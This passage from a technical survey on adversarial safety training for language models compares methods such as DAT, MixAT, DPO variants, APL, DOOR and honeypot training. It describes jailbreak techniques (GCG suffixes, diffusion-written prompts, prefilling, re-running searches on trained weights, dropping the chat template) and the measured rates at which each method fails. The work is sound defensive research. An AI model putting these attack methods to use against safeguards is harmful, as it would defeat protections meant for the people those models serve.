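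For any one response, a distance of $\varepsilon$ means that turning one distribution into the other requires moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from some prompts to others. In the worst case, the loss on that share changes from $M$ to $-M$, which shifts the average by $2M\varepsilon$. Averaging over responses proves the result. With $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 1. With $\varepsilon=1$, they differ by at most 10, which is true of any two averages between −5 and 5, so the bound adds no information.

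All of this depends on $\varepsilon$, which nobody has measured. Two models of long texts can easily differ a lot by this measure. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Developers usually filter harmful content out of training data, so a diffusion model may be unreliable at guessing what would have preceded a harmful response.

The training procedure also doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Keeping the best 16 of 1,000 prompts changes the distribution, and removing the threshold leaves the loss without the limit $M$, although clipping the loss would restore a limit. Because the population risk is an average, a strange prompt that works every time adds almost nothing to it if people rarely write such prompts, but an attacker will use it anyway. The bound is a reason to use a more faithful sampler, but it doesn't certify the trained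 models.

### Results against MixAT and other methods

Hu and colleagues tested DAT on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. They compared it with continuous training, latent adversarial training, the version of MixAT that includes GCG suffixes, and circuit breakers, a method that redirects a model's internal representations of harmful content. The diffusion attack sends the model prompts sampled by the same method as DAT's training prompts. The "plain, repeated" attack sends the unchanged request 1,000 times. The last column gives the share of safe XSTest requests that the model answered, where higher is better.

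| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain, repeated | Diffusion | Any of the five | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
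| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Continuous only | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

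DAT did much better than MixAT in the worst case, with 36% against 77% on Llama and 18% against 75% on Qwen (lower is better). Nearly all of that lead comes from the diffusion attack, which resembles DAT's own training data. Against the other four attacks, MixAT did slightly better on Llama and about equally well on Qwen.

The result is still important because it shows a weakness in every earlier method. MixAT did well in its own tests, but fluent prompts from an off-the-shelf model broke it on three out of four requests. However, the experiment cannot show that DAT has closed the coverage gap in general. A fairer test would use natural prompts from a source that neither method had trained on. The five attacks also leave out the past-tense and translated requests that motivate the paper.

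DAT's advantage over MixAT does not come from refusing more requests. On Llama, the DAT and MixAT models answered almost the same share of the safe requests in XSTest, and on Qwen the DAT model answered more. Models trained with either method answered far fewer safe requests than the original models did. The circuit-breaker model's higher score is not comparable because its developers used XSTest in training.

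The results for training on diffusion prompts alone support the division into two errors. Without continuous perturbations, the model resisted the diffusion attack best, with a 23% attack success rate, but Best-of-N still broke it on 88% of requests. The model trained only with continuous perturbations had the opposite weakness. DAT was slightly more vulnerable to the diffusion attack than the model trained on diffusion prompts alone, but more resistant to the other four attacks.

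Hu and colleagues also varied the training prompts for Llama. Raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, while the share of XSTest prompts the model answered stayed near 40%. Training on the 16 worst prompts out of 1,000 instead of the 16 best raised the success rate from 22% to 61%, at equal compliance with harmless requests, so 16 bad prompts per behaviour protected the model less than one good prompt did.

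They conclude that training prompts must be natural triggers of harmful responses, and attribute MixAT's weakness to its reliance on attacks tailored to one model. The experiment does not show that the attacks have to be natural, because all 32 prompts came from the same diffusion model and the best differed from the worst in whether they worked on the target. It does show that a developer should train on attacks that succeed, which agrees with Gupta and colleagues' finding that the hardest half of their prompts protected better than a random half. MixAT is also not a clear example of the opposite approach, since far more of its training attacks started from fluent paraphrases than from GCG suffixes.

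### How such prompts compare with optimized suffixes

An attack that works on many models is useful to a developer, who can train several models on one dataset and has less reason to worry that the prompts will stop working after a few weight updates. Prompts written by diffusion models transfer well between models. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), which introduced the sampling method, tested 100 attacks of each type per request on GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, with its reasoning set to the minimum. The diffusion prompts broke it on 53% of requests, compared with 4% for GCG suffixes computed on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

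Fluent attacks do not always transfer between models, however. The prompts in Samvelyan and colleagues' archives kept about half their success rate on average when used against another model. Prompts found on Llama 2 worked 64% of the time on Mistral, which is easier to break, while prompts found on Mistral worked 1% of the time on Llama 2. A developer therefore gets more reusable data by searching for attacks on a well-defended model.

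Some optimized attacks transfer relatively well. Of the 13 attacks that Xu and colleagues transferred between models, the most transferable combines a human-written template with a token search. Its transfer rate was 43%, compared with 36% for persuasive rewording and 28% for PAIR. Plain GCG was not among the 13.

Model-written prompts are also more varied. Hu and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each method's attacks were to one another, on a scale where 1 means identical. The diffusion prompts averaged 0.18, lower than GCG's or Best-of-N's. Model-written prompts also read like ordinary text. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and successful WildTeaming attacks on Vicuna averaged 8.7, compared with 4,063 for GCG's. A model trained on GCG suffixes can learn to refuse anything that looks like gibberish, as R2D2 apparently did. That shortcut doesn't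 work on fluent attacks, although the WildJailbreak experiments showed that they can have a recognizable style of their own.

The largest difference is in compute. *WildTeaming at Scale* estimates that GCG needs about 15 hours on an A100 to produce 30 candidates for one request, or half an hour each. At that rate, GCG would have taken 4.7 years on one A100 to produce as many prompts as WildJailbreak's 82,728 adversarial harmful ones. A standard GCG search would need about 410 million forward passes for DAT's 1,600 prompts. Sampling 100,000 diffusion prompts takes about 6.4 million, if each needs 64 rounds of filling in, as in the original diffusion attack. The diffusion figure leaves out the target's responses and the judge, and the passes differ in length, but the saving is clearly large.

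Each step of Rainbow Teaming takes seven model calls: two to rewrite the prompt, one for the target's response and four for the judge. With 2,000 steps in batches of 16, one run makes 224,000 calls to fill an archive of 100 prompts, and the 15 archives in the dataset required about 3.4 million. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that earlier versions of an archive also contain usable prompts, which could make the dataset up to ten times as large without more computation.

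## Preference objectives trained on attack prompts

Most of the methods so far train the model to imitate a refusal to each attack prompt, and some add an away loss. A preference objective instead trains the model to favour a safe answer to each prompt over a harmful one.

Imitation trains the limerick model only on the refusal, "I can't write limericks". Making the refusal more likely leaves less probability for everything else, but the loss doesn't include the limerick itself, so imitation hasn't taught the model to stop if an attacker gets it to write the first line. An away loss directly makes the limerick less likely, but it can damage the model if nothing limits it. Jain and colleagues' models ended up repeating a single token. A preference objective trains on both answers and pushes less as the model favors the refusal more strongly over the limerick.

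### Direct Preference Optimization

DPO is a shortcut through RLHF, which looks for a model that earns a high reward without moving too far from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution to that problem:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The best model $\pi_r$ takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies up the responses with a high reward $r$. The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is too expensive to compute because it sums over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives

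$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

A reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into that loss and trained the language model on it directly:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(x,y_s)-\Delta_\theta(x,y_h)]\big),\qquad \Delta_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

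For jailbreak training, $x$ is the attack prompt, $y_s$ the safe answer and $y_h$ the harmful one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference, usually the same model before this stage. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference, and a smaller value lets it move further away. $\Delta_\theta$ is an answer's log probability under the model minus its log probability under the reference, and the margin is $\beta$ times the difference between $\Delta_\theta$ for the safe answer and $\Delta_\theta$ for the harmful one. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) still sets up safety training this way, with a refusal as the chosen response and prohibited content as the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it learns one implicitly, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses.

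Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and an attack prompt asks for a limerick. The model gives the refusal a log probability of −2 and the limerick −1, while the reference model gives them −3 and −1. Training has raised the refusal's log probability by 1 and left the limerick's unchanged, so the margin is $0.1\times(1-0)=0.1$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.1)\approx0.644$. Before training, the two models were identical, so the margin was zero and the loss was 0.693.

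The loss has fallen, but the limerick is still more likely than the refusal, at 37% against 14%. DPO measures how far the two answers have moved since the reference model, and quite different movements can give the same loss:

| Change from the reference | Refusal, log probability | Limerick, log probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −1 | 0.693 |
| Refusal more likely | −2 | −1 | 0.644 |
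| Limerick less likely | −3 | −2 | 0.644 |
| Both less likely | −4 | −3 | 0.644 |

If both answers in the training pair become less likely, and their combined probability falls from 42% to 7%, the lost 35 percentage points go to answers outside the pair. Some of those could also be limericks.

The gradient shows how training moves the weights. Writing $m$ for the margin,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)\big]$$

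A training step goes against the gradient, so it raises the probability of the safe answer and lowers that of the harmful one, much as the toward and away losses do. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the update. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.475 in the example and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this factor, but they tested DPO on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, not on jailbreaks.

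### Fixed prompts and the missing search

A developer can run DPO on any set of attack prompts. *SecAlign* (2024) uses DPO to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the user wants the model to process. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the email contains "write a limerick instead", the chosen response is the summary and the rejected one is the limerick. A program builds the pairs by joining strings from existing training examples. In 90% of cases it only inserts the extra instruction, and in the rest it also imitates the markers that separate instructions from data.

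Nobody has to label these preference pairs, because the user's instruction always takes priority over any instruction in the data. That rule doesn't work for jailbreaks, where the harmful request comes from the user. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that *SecAlign*'s training cut the success rate of both hand-written and GCG-optimized injections to around zero, but the paper also broke defences of this kind with attacks tailored to the model's architecture.

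Plain DPO does not search for attack prompts. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, point out that its objective contains "no inner maximization over perturbations of x" and minimizes only the average loss. If the loss is 0.1 on 99% of prompts and 5 on the remaining 1%, the average is about 0.15. Training looks nearly finished, but an attacker will look for the 1%. *A-IPO* addresses this by inferring the user's intent, which does not involve searching for attack prompts either.

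An adversarial version puts the search back. With $m_\theta(x')$ for the DPO margin on prompt $x'$, and $\mathcal N(x)$ for the set of prompts the search may use, it is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y_s,y_h)}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal N(x)}-\log\sigma\big(m_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

With a fixed dataset, $\mathcal N(x)$ contains only the one prompt that somebody wrote. Otherwise, a token search, gradient steps on the embeddings, or a second language model can supply the prompts.

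Formally, this objective is closer to the original min-max problem than R2D2's, because the inner search raises the same loss that the outer update lowers. But when training begins, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is zero on every prompt and the search can't use it to separate effective attacks from useless ones. The two adversarial methods below both change the formula in ways that avoid this problem.

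### A preference loss with continuous attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues built their version, called CAPO, on Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. Its attacks are continuous perturbations, found in ten gradient steps. The method minimizes

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}$$

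where $\delta$ is a perturbation chosen to make the harmful answer likely. (The published formula has a minus sign in front, which suits DPO's logarithm but not a square.)

A larger margin always lowers the DPO loss, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at a target margin. With $\beta=0.25$, the target for the margin $h$ is 2, and values of 1 and 3 both give a loss of 1. Having a target makes the model less likely to overfit. A smaller $\beta$ sets a higher target. As Xhonneux and colleagues raised $\beta$ towards 0.5 on Gemma 2B, GCG's final loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8, meaning that attacks became much easier, while the MMLU score rose from about 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 38%.

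The model in training receives the perturbed request, and the reference model receives the clean one. Suppose the reference gives the refusal a log probability of −1 and the limerick −4, and the perturbation reverses these values in the model being trained. Then $h$ is $(-4+1)-(-1+4)=-6$ and the loss is 64. If the reference had received the same perturbation, $h$ would have been zero at the start of training and the loss only 4, however damaging the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues report that training with DPO became unstable when they perturbed the reference's input.

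Preference training without attacks changed GCG's success rate by 2.5 points, or one request in 40, lowering it on Gemma and raising it on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. With attacks, the rate fell from 70% to 17.5% on Gemma and from 25% to zero on Phi-3-Mini. The robustness therefore came from the inner search, but even a very short search was enough. With one gradient step instead of ten, GCG's success rate on Gemma fell by 62.5 points, though the model lost slightly more usefulness than with ten.

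The same paper trained both models with toward, away and utility losses, so it comes closest to a direct comparison under attack. In the table, the in-context attack puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request, and the harmless questions come from the Harmless test.

| Test | Phi-3-Mini, original | Toward and away | Preference | Gemma 2B, original | Toward and away | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
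| GCG success | 25% | 5% | 0% | 70% | 5% | 17.5% |
| AutoDAN success | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 5% |
| PAIR success | 40% | 40% | 0% | 27.5% | 15% | 12.5% |
| In-context attack success | 85% | 0% | 17.5% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless questions answered | 97.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.14 | 7.39 | 7.53 | 5.76 | 4.64 | 4.58 |

On Phi-3-Mini, the preference loss did better than the toward and away losses on almost every measure, stopping PAIR while refusing far fewer harmless questions. On Gemma, the two performed about equally, except against GCG, where the toward and away losses did better. On Phi-3-Mini, politely worded harmful requests succeeded in 10% of attempts after toward-and-away training and never after preference training. These rates were reversed on Gemma.

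The runs differed in more than the loss. According to the paper's compute figures, preference training used 23,040 attacked examples, while the other method used 6,240. The preference runs also used smaller perturbations and no ordinary conversations, relying on the reference model to preserve normal behaviour. Any of these differences could explain the results on Phi-3-Mini.

### A language model that supplies the prompts

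Adversarial Preference Learning (APL) trains two copies of a model against each other, using prompts made of real text (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*). One copy, the attacker, rewrites requests, and the other, the defender, learns to resist the rewritten versions.

In each round, the attacker writes eight versions of each of 1,024 prompts. The program scores every version $x'$ by

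$$R(x')=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x')}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x')}$$

and picks out the most and least effective. The attacker then trains with DPO to prefer writing the most effective version to the least effective one. The defender trains with DPO on the most effective version, with the safe answer as the winner. With the log probabilities from the worked example and $\alpha=0.2$, the score is $1-0.2\times2=0.6$.

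Scoring each version takes four forward passes, to find the probabilities of two answers under two models. Scoring all eight takes 32, compared with 256,500 for a standard GCG search. The attacker also has to write the prompts, but that adds little compute by comparison. Because the search tries only eight versions, its quality depends mostly on how good the attacker becomes at writing them.

When $\alpha$ is 1, the score is the DPO margin divided by $\beta$ with its sign reversed, so choosing the highest score is the inner step of the min-max problem. But both copies start out identical to the reference, so every score is zero in the first round. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues got their worst result with $\alpha=1$. A judge model preferred the defender's responses to the original model's on 65% of test prompts, compared with 83% at $\alpha=0.2$, their best result. The win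 rate was 72% at both 0.1 and 0.4, and there were only 60 test prompts, so some of the advantage of 0.2 is probably luck.

APL identifies successful attacks by comparing the probabilities of two stored answers, so it needs no judge. But it misses prompts that elicit a different harmful answer, and its score does not measure whether a rewritten prompt keeps the meaning of the original. The stored answers come from Anthropic's red-teaming comparisons, in which the preferred response is sometimes merely the less bad of the two.

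Wang and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B. The table gives success rates for several HarmBench attacks. The zero-shot attack works like the few-shot one, except that the model rewriting the requests gets no earlier examples.

| Training | Plain requests | Zero-shot | Few-shot | GCG | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 46.3% | 43.8% | 67.5% | 6.78 |
| Plain DPO | 32.5% | 33.0% | 33.8% | 58.8% | 6.85 |
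| CAPO | 33.8% | 27.5% | 40.0% | 53.8% | 6.66 |
| APL, attacker not trained | 31.3% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 6.53 |
| APL, reward model scores attacks | 22.5% | 23.3% | 22.5% | 48.8% | 6.88 |
| APL | 11.3% | 16.0% | 23.8% | 41.3% | 6.59 |

Adding rewrites from an untrained attacker to plain DPO barely improved robustness. The improvement came from training the attacker, and it extended even to GCG, whose suffixes look nothing like the attacker's prose. GCG still succeeded on 41% of requests against the finished model. On Llama 3 8B, which already refused most attacks, APL lowered the success rate of few-shot attacks from 17.5% to 6.3%, but GCG's only from 16.3% to 13.8%.

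It is hard to say how much of this came from refusing more. Wang and colleagues report that refusals on XSTest rose from 20.0% to 40.89%, and acknowledge that false refusals increased. They describe the test as 250 safe prompts, but every result would then be a multiple of 0.4%, and 40.89% is not. Eleven of the twelve XSTest figures in the paper fit 450 prompts, the size of the full XSTest set, which includes 200 unsafe requests. If the researchers counted those too, a perfect model would refuse 44.4% of the prompts, and the increase from 90 refusals to 184 could be largely correct refusals.

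### Refusing after a harmful beginning

In a prefilling attack, an attacker who controls how a response starts writes the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO prepares a model badly for this attack because its training signal weakens as soon as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers has grown a little.

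At $\beta=0.5$, the value they used, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.007 once the gap in log probability has widened by 10. For a harmful answer of 100 tokens, an average drop of 0.1 per token is enough, which makes each token about 10% less likely. Training could almost stall at that point even if the refusal has not become any more likely.

Their alternative, called DOOR, separates the two jobs, with $\Delta_\theta$ as in DPO:

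$$\mathcal L_{\text{DOOR}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x\oplus y_{h,<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_h)\big)$$

The first term uses ordinary imitation to train the model to refuse after the opening tokens $y_{h,<k}$ of a harmful answer, where the cut-off $k$ is random. The limerick model, for example, would have to switch to refusing after "There once was a". The push towards refusal no longer depends on the harmful answer, so it does not fade when that answer becomes unlikely.

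The second term is Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which resembles DPO with the safe answer removed. It lowers the harmful answer's probability relative to the reference model, and its gradient weight shrinks as that probability falls. At $\beta=0.5$, once the answer is a hundred times less likely than under the reference model, the weight is about 18% of its original value. Zhao and colleagues also tried plain gradient ascent, which doesn't weaken in this way, and found that it caused a large drop in scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests.

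A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that turn a response into a refusal. Each token's weight is $(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/\tau}$, where $\pi^*$ is its probability under a model already trained for safety, for instance with DPO, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model, and $\tau$ is 5. If "cannot" has a probability of 0.32 under the safety-trained model and 0.01 under the reference model, its weight is $32^{1/5}=2$. A token that has the same probability under both models has a weight of 1.

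Zhao and colleagues compared the losses on 400 harmful requests. The original model wrote the safe answers, and a copy fine-tuned to comply wrote the harmful ones. They added 400 ordinary instructions to preserve usefulness. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, where HellaSwag is a test of common-sense reasoning:

| Training | Prefilling success | GCG success | AutoDAN success | Multi-turn success | HellaSwag |
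|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 57.7% |
| Imitation with harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 56.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 57.3% |

Imitation with harmful openings produced most of the improvement against prefilling, and DPO was clearly weaker. The unlearning term added a few points against prefilling and about five against GCG. It is unclear whether the DPO row includes the harmful openings. If not, some of DPO's disadvantage comes from the data, although Zhao and colleagues found that the openings helped DPO less than they helped imitation.

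The models' probabilities support this explanation. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the refusal an even lower probability than the untrained model did. This is the outcome from the limerick example in which both answers become less likely but the loss still falls.

The evidence on other attacks is weaker. Zhao and colleagues computed the GCG and AutoDAN prompts only against the original model and reused them on every trained version. Lan and colleagues' tests of R2D2 showed that stored suffixes can badly understate a model's vulnerability. The multi-turn conversations also came from attacks on the original model. There were about 94 for Llama, so W-DOOR's improvement over DPO amounts to seven conversations.

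No loss function lowered Llama's HellaSwag score by more than 1.3 points. On Gemma 2 2B, DPO lowered the score from 53.6% to 47.8%, compared with 51.3% for imitation and 50.7% for W-DOOR. The paper's XSTest figures range from 40% to 46% for the four trained versions of each model. These figures provide little evidence about over-refusal because they are more consistent with a count over all 450 prompts than over only the 350 safe ones described in the paper.

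Zhao and colleagues trained on plain requests, so their experiment doesn't compare losses under adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues trained under attack but changed several other settings along with the loss. Wang and colleagues compared APL with other preference methods but not with toward and away losses. None of them trained one model twice on the same discrete attack prompts, once with toward and away losses and once with a preference loss. R2D2's program would be convenient for this comparison, since a developer could keep the pool of suffixes and change only the loss.

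### Ranking a useless answer above a harmful one

*Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) pairs the rejected answer with a honeypot instead of a refusal. A honeypot is a response that looks harmful but would not help anyone. For the limerick model, it might be five lines that are laid out as a poem but don't rhyme or scan. The aim is for any attack that gets past the model's defences to produce something useless.

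The model does not learn that honeypots are good answers. Separate terms in the loss penalize both honeypots and truly harmful responses, and the preference term only ranks one above the other:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_{hp})-s_\theta(x,y_h)-\gamma\big]\Big),\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $y_{hp}$ is the honeypot, $s_\theta$ is the average log probability per token, and $\gamma$ is a required gap. The loss uses no reference model because Simko and colleagues did not want the original model's existing biases to affect the ranking. It therefore compares how likely the two answers are under the current model, not how much their likelihoods have changed from the original model.

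The training data consists of about 5,000 harmful requests with answers, and an uncensored model wrote the honeypots. The method uses a fixed set of prompts instead of searching for new ones, so it is preference training but not adversarial training in the strict sense.

Automatic judges flagged 91% of the honeypots and 93% of the truly harmful answers as harmful. But people could tell them apart. On a scale from 0 to 4 for practical usefulness, they rated the honeypots 1.50 and the harmful answers 3.38.

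Simko and colleagues added honeypots to circuit breakers and to a thresholded away loss, which penalizes harmful text until its likelihood falls below a threshold. They then attacked each model with another language model, which was trained by reinforcement learning to find prompts that worked. The table gives the attack's average success rate across four judges and the rate from the one judge that tested for practically useful harm.

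| Model and defence | Average, without honeypots | Average, with honeypots | Useful harm, without | Useful harm, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, thresholded away loss | 78.6% | 59.9% | 58.1% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 47.4% | 54.6% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, thresholded away loss | 74.0% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, circuit breakers | 72.8% | 55.1% | 44.4% | 8.3% |

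Honeypots helped in three of the four cases. The judge for useful harm had instructions to treat honeypots as harmless, which explains some of the improvement in its figures. But the HarmBench judge had no such instructions, and its rate for the thresholded Llama model also fell, from 75.1% to 54.6%. In human ratings of the attacks on Qwen3, average usefulness fell from 2.43 to 1.71 for the thresholded loss and from 1.95 to 0.84 for circuit breakers.

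Honeypot training lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most about 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, mostly rose slightly. The training had apparently not led to plausible nonsense in answers to ordinary questions. However, these tests would not reveal over-refusal.

Llama with circuit breakers got worse on both measures. Simko and colleagues had chosen its settings using embedding attacks, which favoured the strongest preference term they tried, and did not adjust them for the new attacker. A separate test with the thresholded loss also suggests that a strong preference term can make attacks succeed more often. Without the term, embedding attacks succeeded 58.1% of the time and about 58% of those successes were practically useful, so roughly 34% of all attempts produced useful harmful output. A strong term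 lowered the useful share of successes to 43% but raised the success rate to 66.4%, so about 29% of attempts produced useful harmful output. With a weak term, attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time and about 25% of attempts produced such output.

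## Attackers who re-run the search against the trained model

An attacker with a trained model's weights can run the search again on them instead of reusing old suffixes. When Lan and colleagues did this to their R2D2 model, GCG succeeded on 61.3% of behaviours, compared with 25% for stored suffixes.

It is hard to tell from such a result why the training failed. Harm has no exact definition, so some answers in the training examples may have been wrongly labeled safe or harmful. Kim and colleagues ruled out this explanation by using a task with an unambiguous definition of failure.

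### A model that must never say "purple"

In the Purple Problem, any answer is acceptable unless it contains "purple" or "Purple". Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that use the word, each with one answer that contains it and one that doesn't. They trained three models with DPO to prefer the answers without it. When asked what red and blue make, a trained model described a colour between the two.

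They then used GCG to find suffixes that made the trained models begin their answers with "Purple". For adversarial training, they attached one of 20 such suffixes to half of the training questions and continued training with DPO. Finally, they ran GCG again on the resulting models. The table gives the share of 285 test questions on which each model output the word.

| Model and test | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama 2 7B Chat |
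|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain questions | 88.4% | 89.1% | 84.9% |
| DPO, plain questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DPO, GCG suffixes | 98.9% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, plain questions | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, unseen suffixes from the DPO model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, new search | 91.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

A new search against the trained models undid nearly all of the protection shown in the fifth row. The suffixes in that test were not in the training data, so the models had learned more than the 20 training strings, but the suffixes all came from searches on the old weights. The defense would look like a complete success in a paper that stopped at that test.

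The 92.3% for Llama 2 needs a qualification, because Kim and colleagues got the adversarially trained model to say the word only after removing the usual chat template around the prompt. Someone running the model on their own machine can do this, but a user of a company's chat website usually can't. With the template in place, they failed both by hand and with a search of 3,000 steps. The model produced only odd capitalizations such as "PUrPLE", which their definition doesn't count.

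Adversarial training also damaged a protection the models already had. Kim and colleagues translated the questions into French and counted answers containing "violet", the French word for purple. The DPO models used it on less than 2% of questions. After adversarial training, the rates were 32% for Llama-IT, 75% for Vicuna and 27% for Llama 2, and Vicuna's was almost the same as before any training. The researchers had chosen the settings for the DPO models by their French results and those for the adversarially trained models by their English results, which may explain part of the increase.

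### Training and definitions

These failures come from the training, because the definition was perfect and the preference pairs followed it exactly. Clearer rules about harm would therefore not be enough to make refusal training robust. More data would not have solved the problem either, since a tenth of the training set was enough to stop models from saying the word in response to plain questions, and a longer search still broke models trained on all of it.

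The implications for jailbreaks are less certain. The attacker in the Purple Problem needs the model to output only one common word, which is already in the question, whereas a useful answer to a harmful request may run to hundreds of tokens. The adversarial training was also a single round on static attack data, and a dynamic method such as R2D2 might have resisted the attack for longer. However, the defence had an unusual advantage, because Kim and colleagues kept any model that did not obviously degenerate, however much usefulness it had lost.

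A simple program that blocks every answer containing "purple" would have stopped all these attacks, whereas training can fail even with a perfect definition of harm. A filter for real harm is only as good as the definition it uses. When Kim and colleagues used the HarmBench judge to filter Llama 2 Chat's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, it rejected 64.3% of them.

### Giving both sides more compute

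Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested a more thorough form of adversarial training and measured how the balance between attacker and defender changes as each uses more compute. They mostly used language models as classifiers, for tasks such as recognizing spam or judging which of two conversations is less harmful. Failure is again clearly defined, because an attack succeeds if it makes the model mislabel an example it had labelled correctly.

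The experiments used two families of open models. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion, though adversarial training stopped at 7 billion for Qwen2.5. The main attack, GCG, searched for a separate 10-token suffix for each example. The other attacks were random tokens and BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time without gradients.

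In each round of training, the program attacked 200 examples using the model's current weights and added them to a pool. It then trained the model on 1,000 examples, drawing up to 80% of them from the pool and favouring recent attacks and those with a high loss. The search grew from 8 GCG steps to 64 during training, because a short search stops finding anything once the model has improved. R2D2 used five steps throughout.

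This training worked much better than the single round in the Purple Problem. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. The protection also held against searches with twice as many steps as the longest used in training. But the attack success rate still rose smoothly as the attacker added compute, without leveling off.

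### Who gains from a doubling

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the results for each model lie roughly on a line. If $C_D$ is the training compute and $C_A$ is the attack compute for one input, a line with slope $s$ means

$$C_A=k\,C_D^{\,s}$$

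where $k$ is a constant for that model. With a slope of 1, an attacker would have to double the search every time the developer doubled the training. Every slope they measured was below 1. Suppose it were 0.5. Doubling the training would then force the attacker to spend only $2^{0.5}\approx1.4$ times as much, and an attacker who also doubled would end up ahead. A hundredfold increase in training would require only a tenfold increase in the attack.

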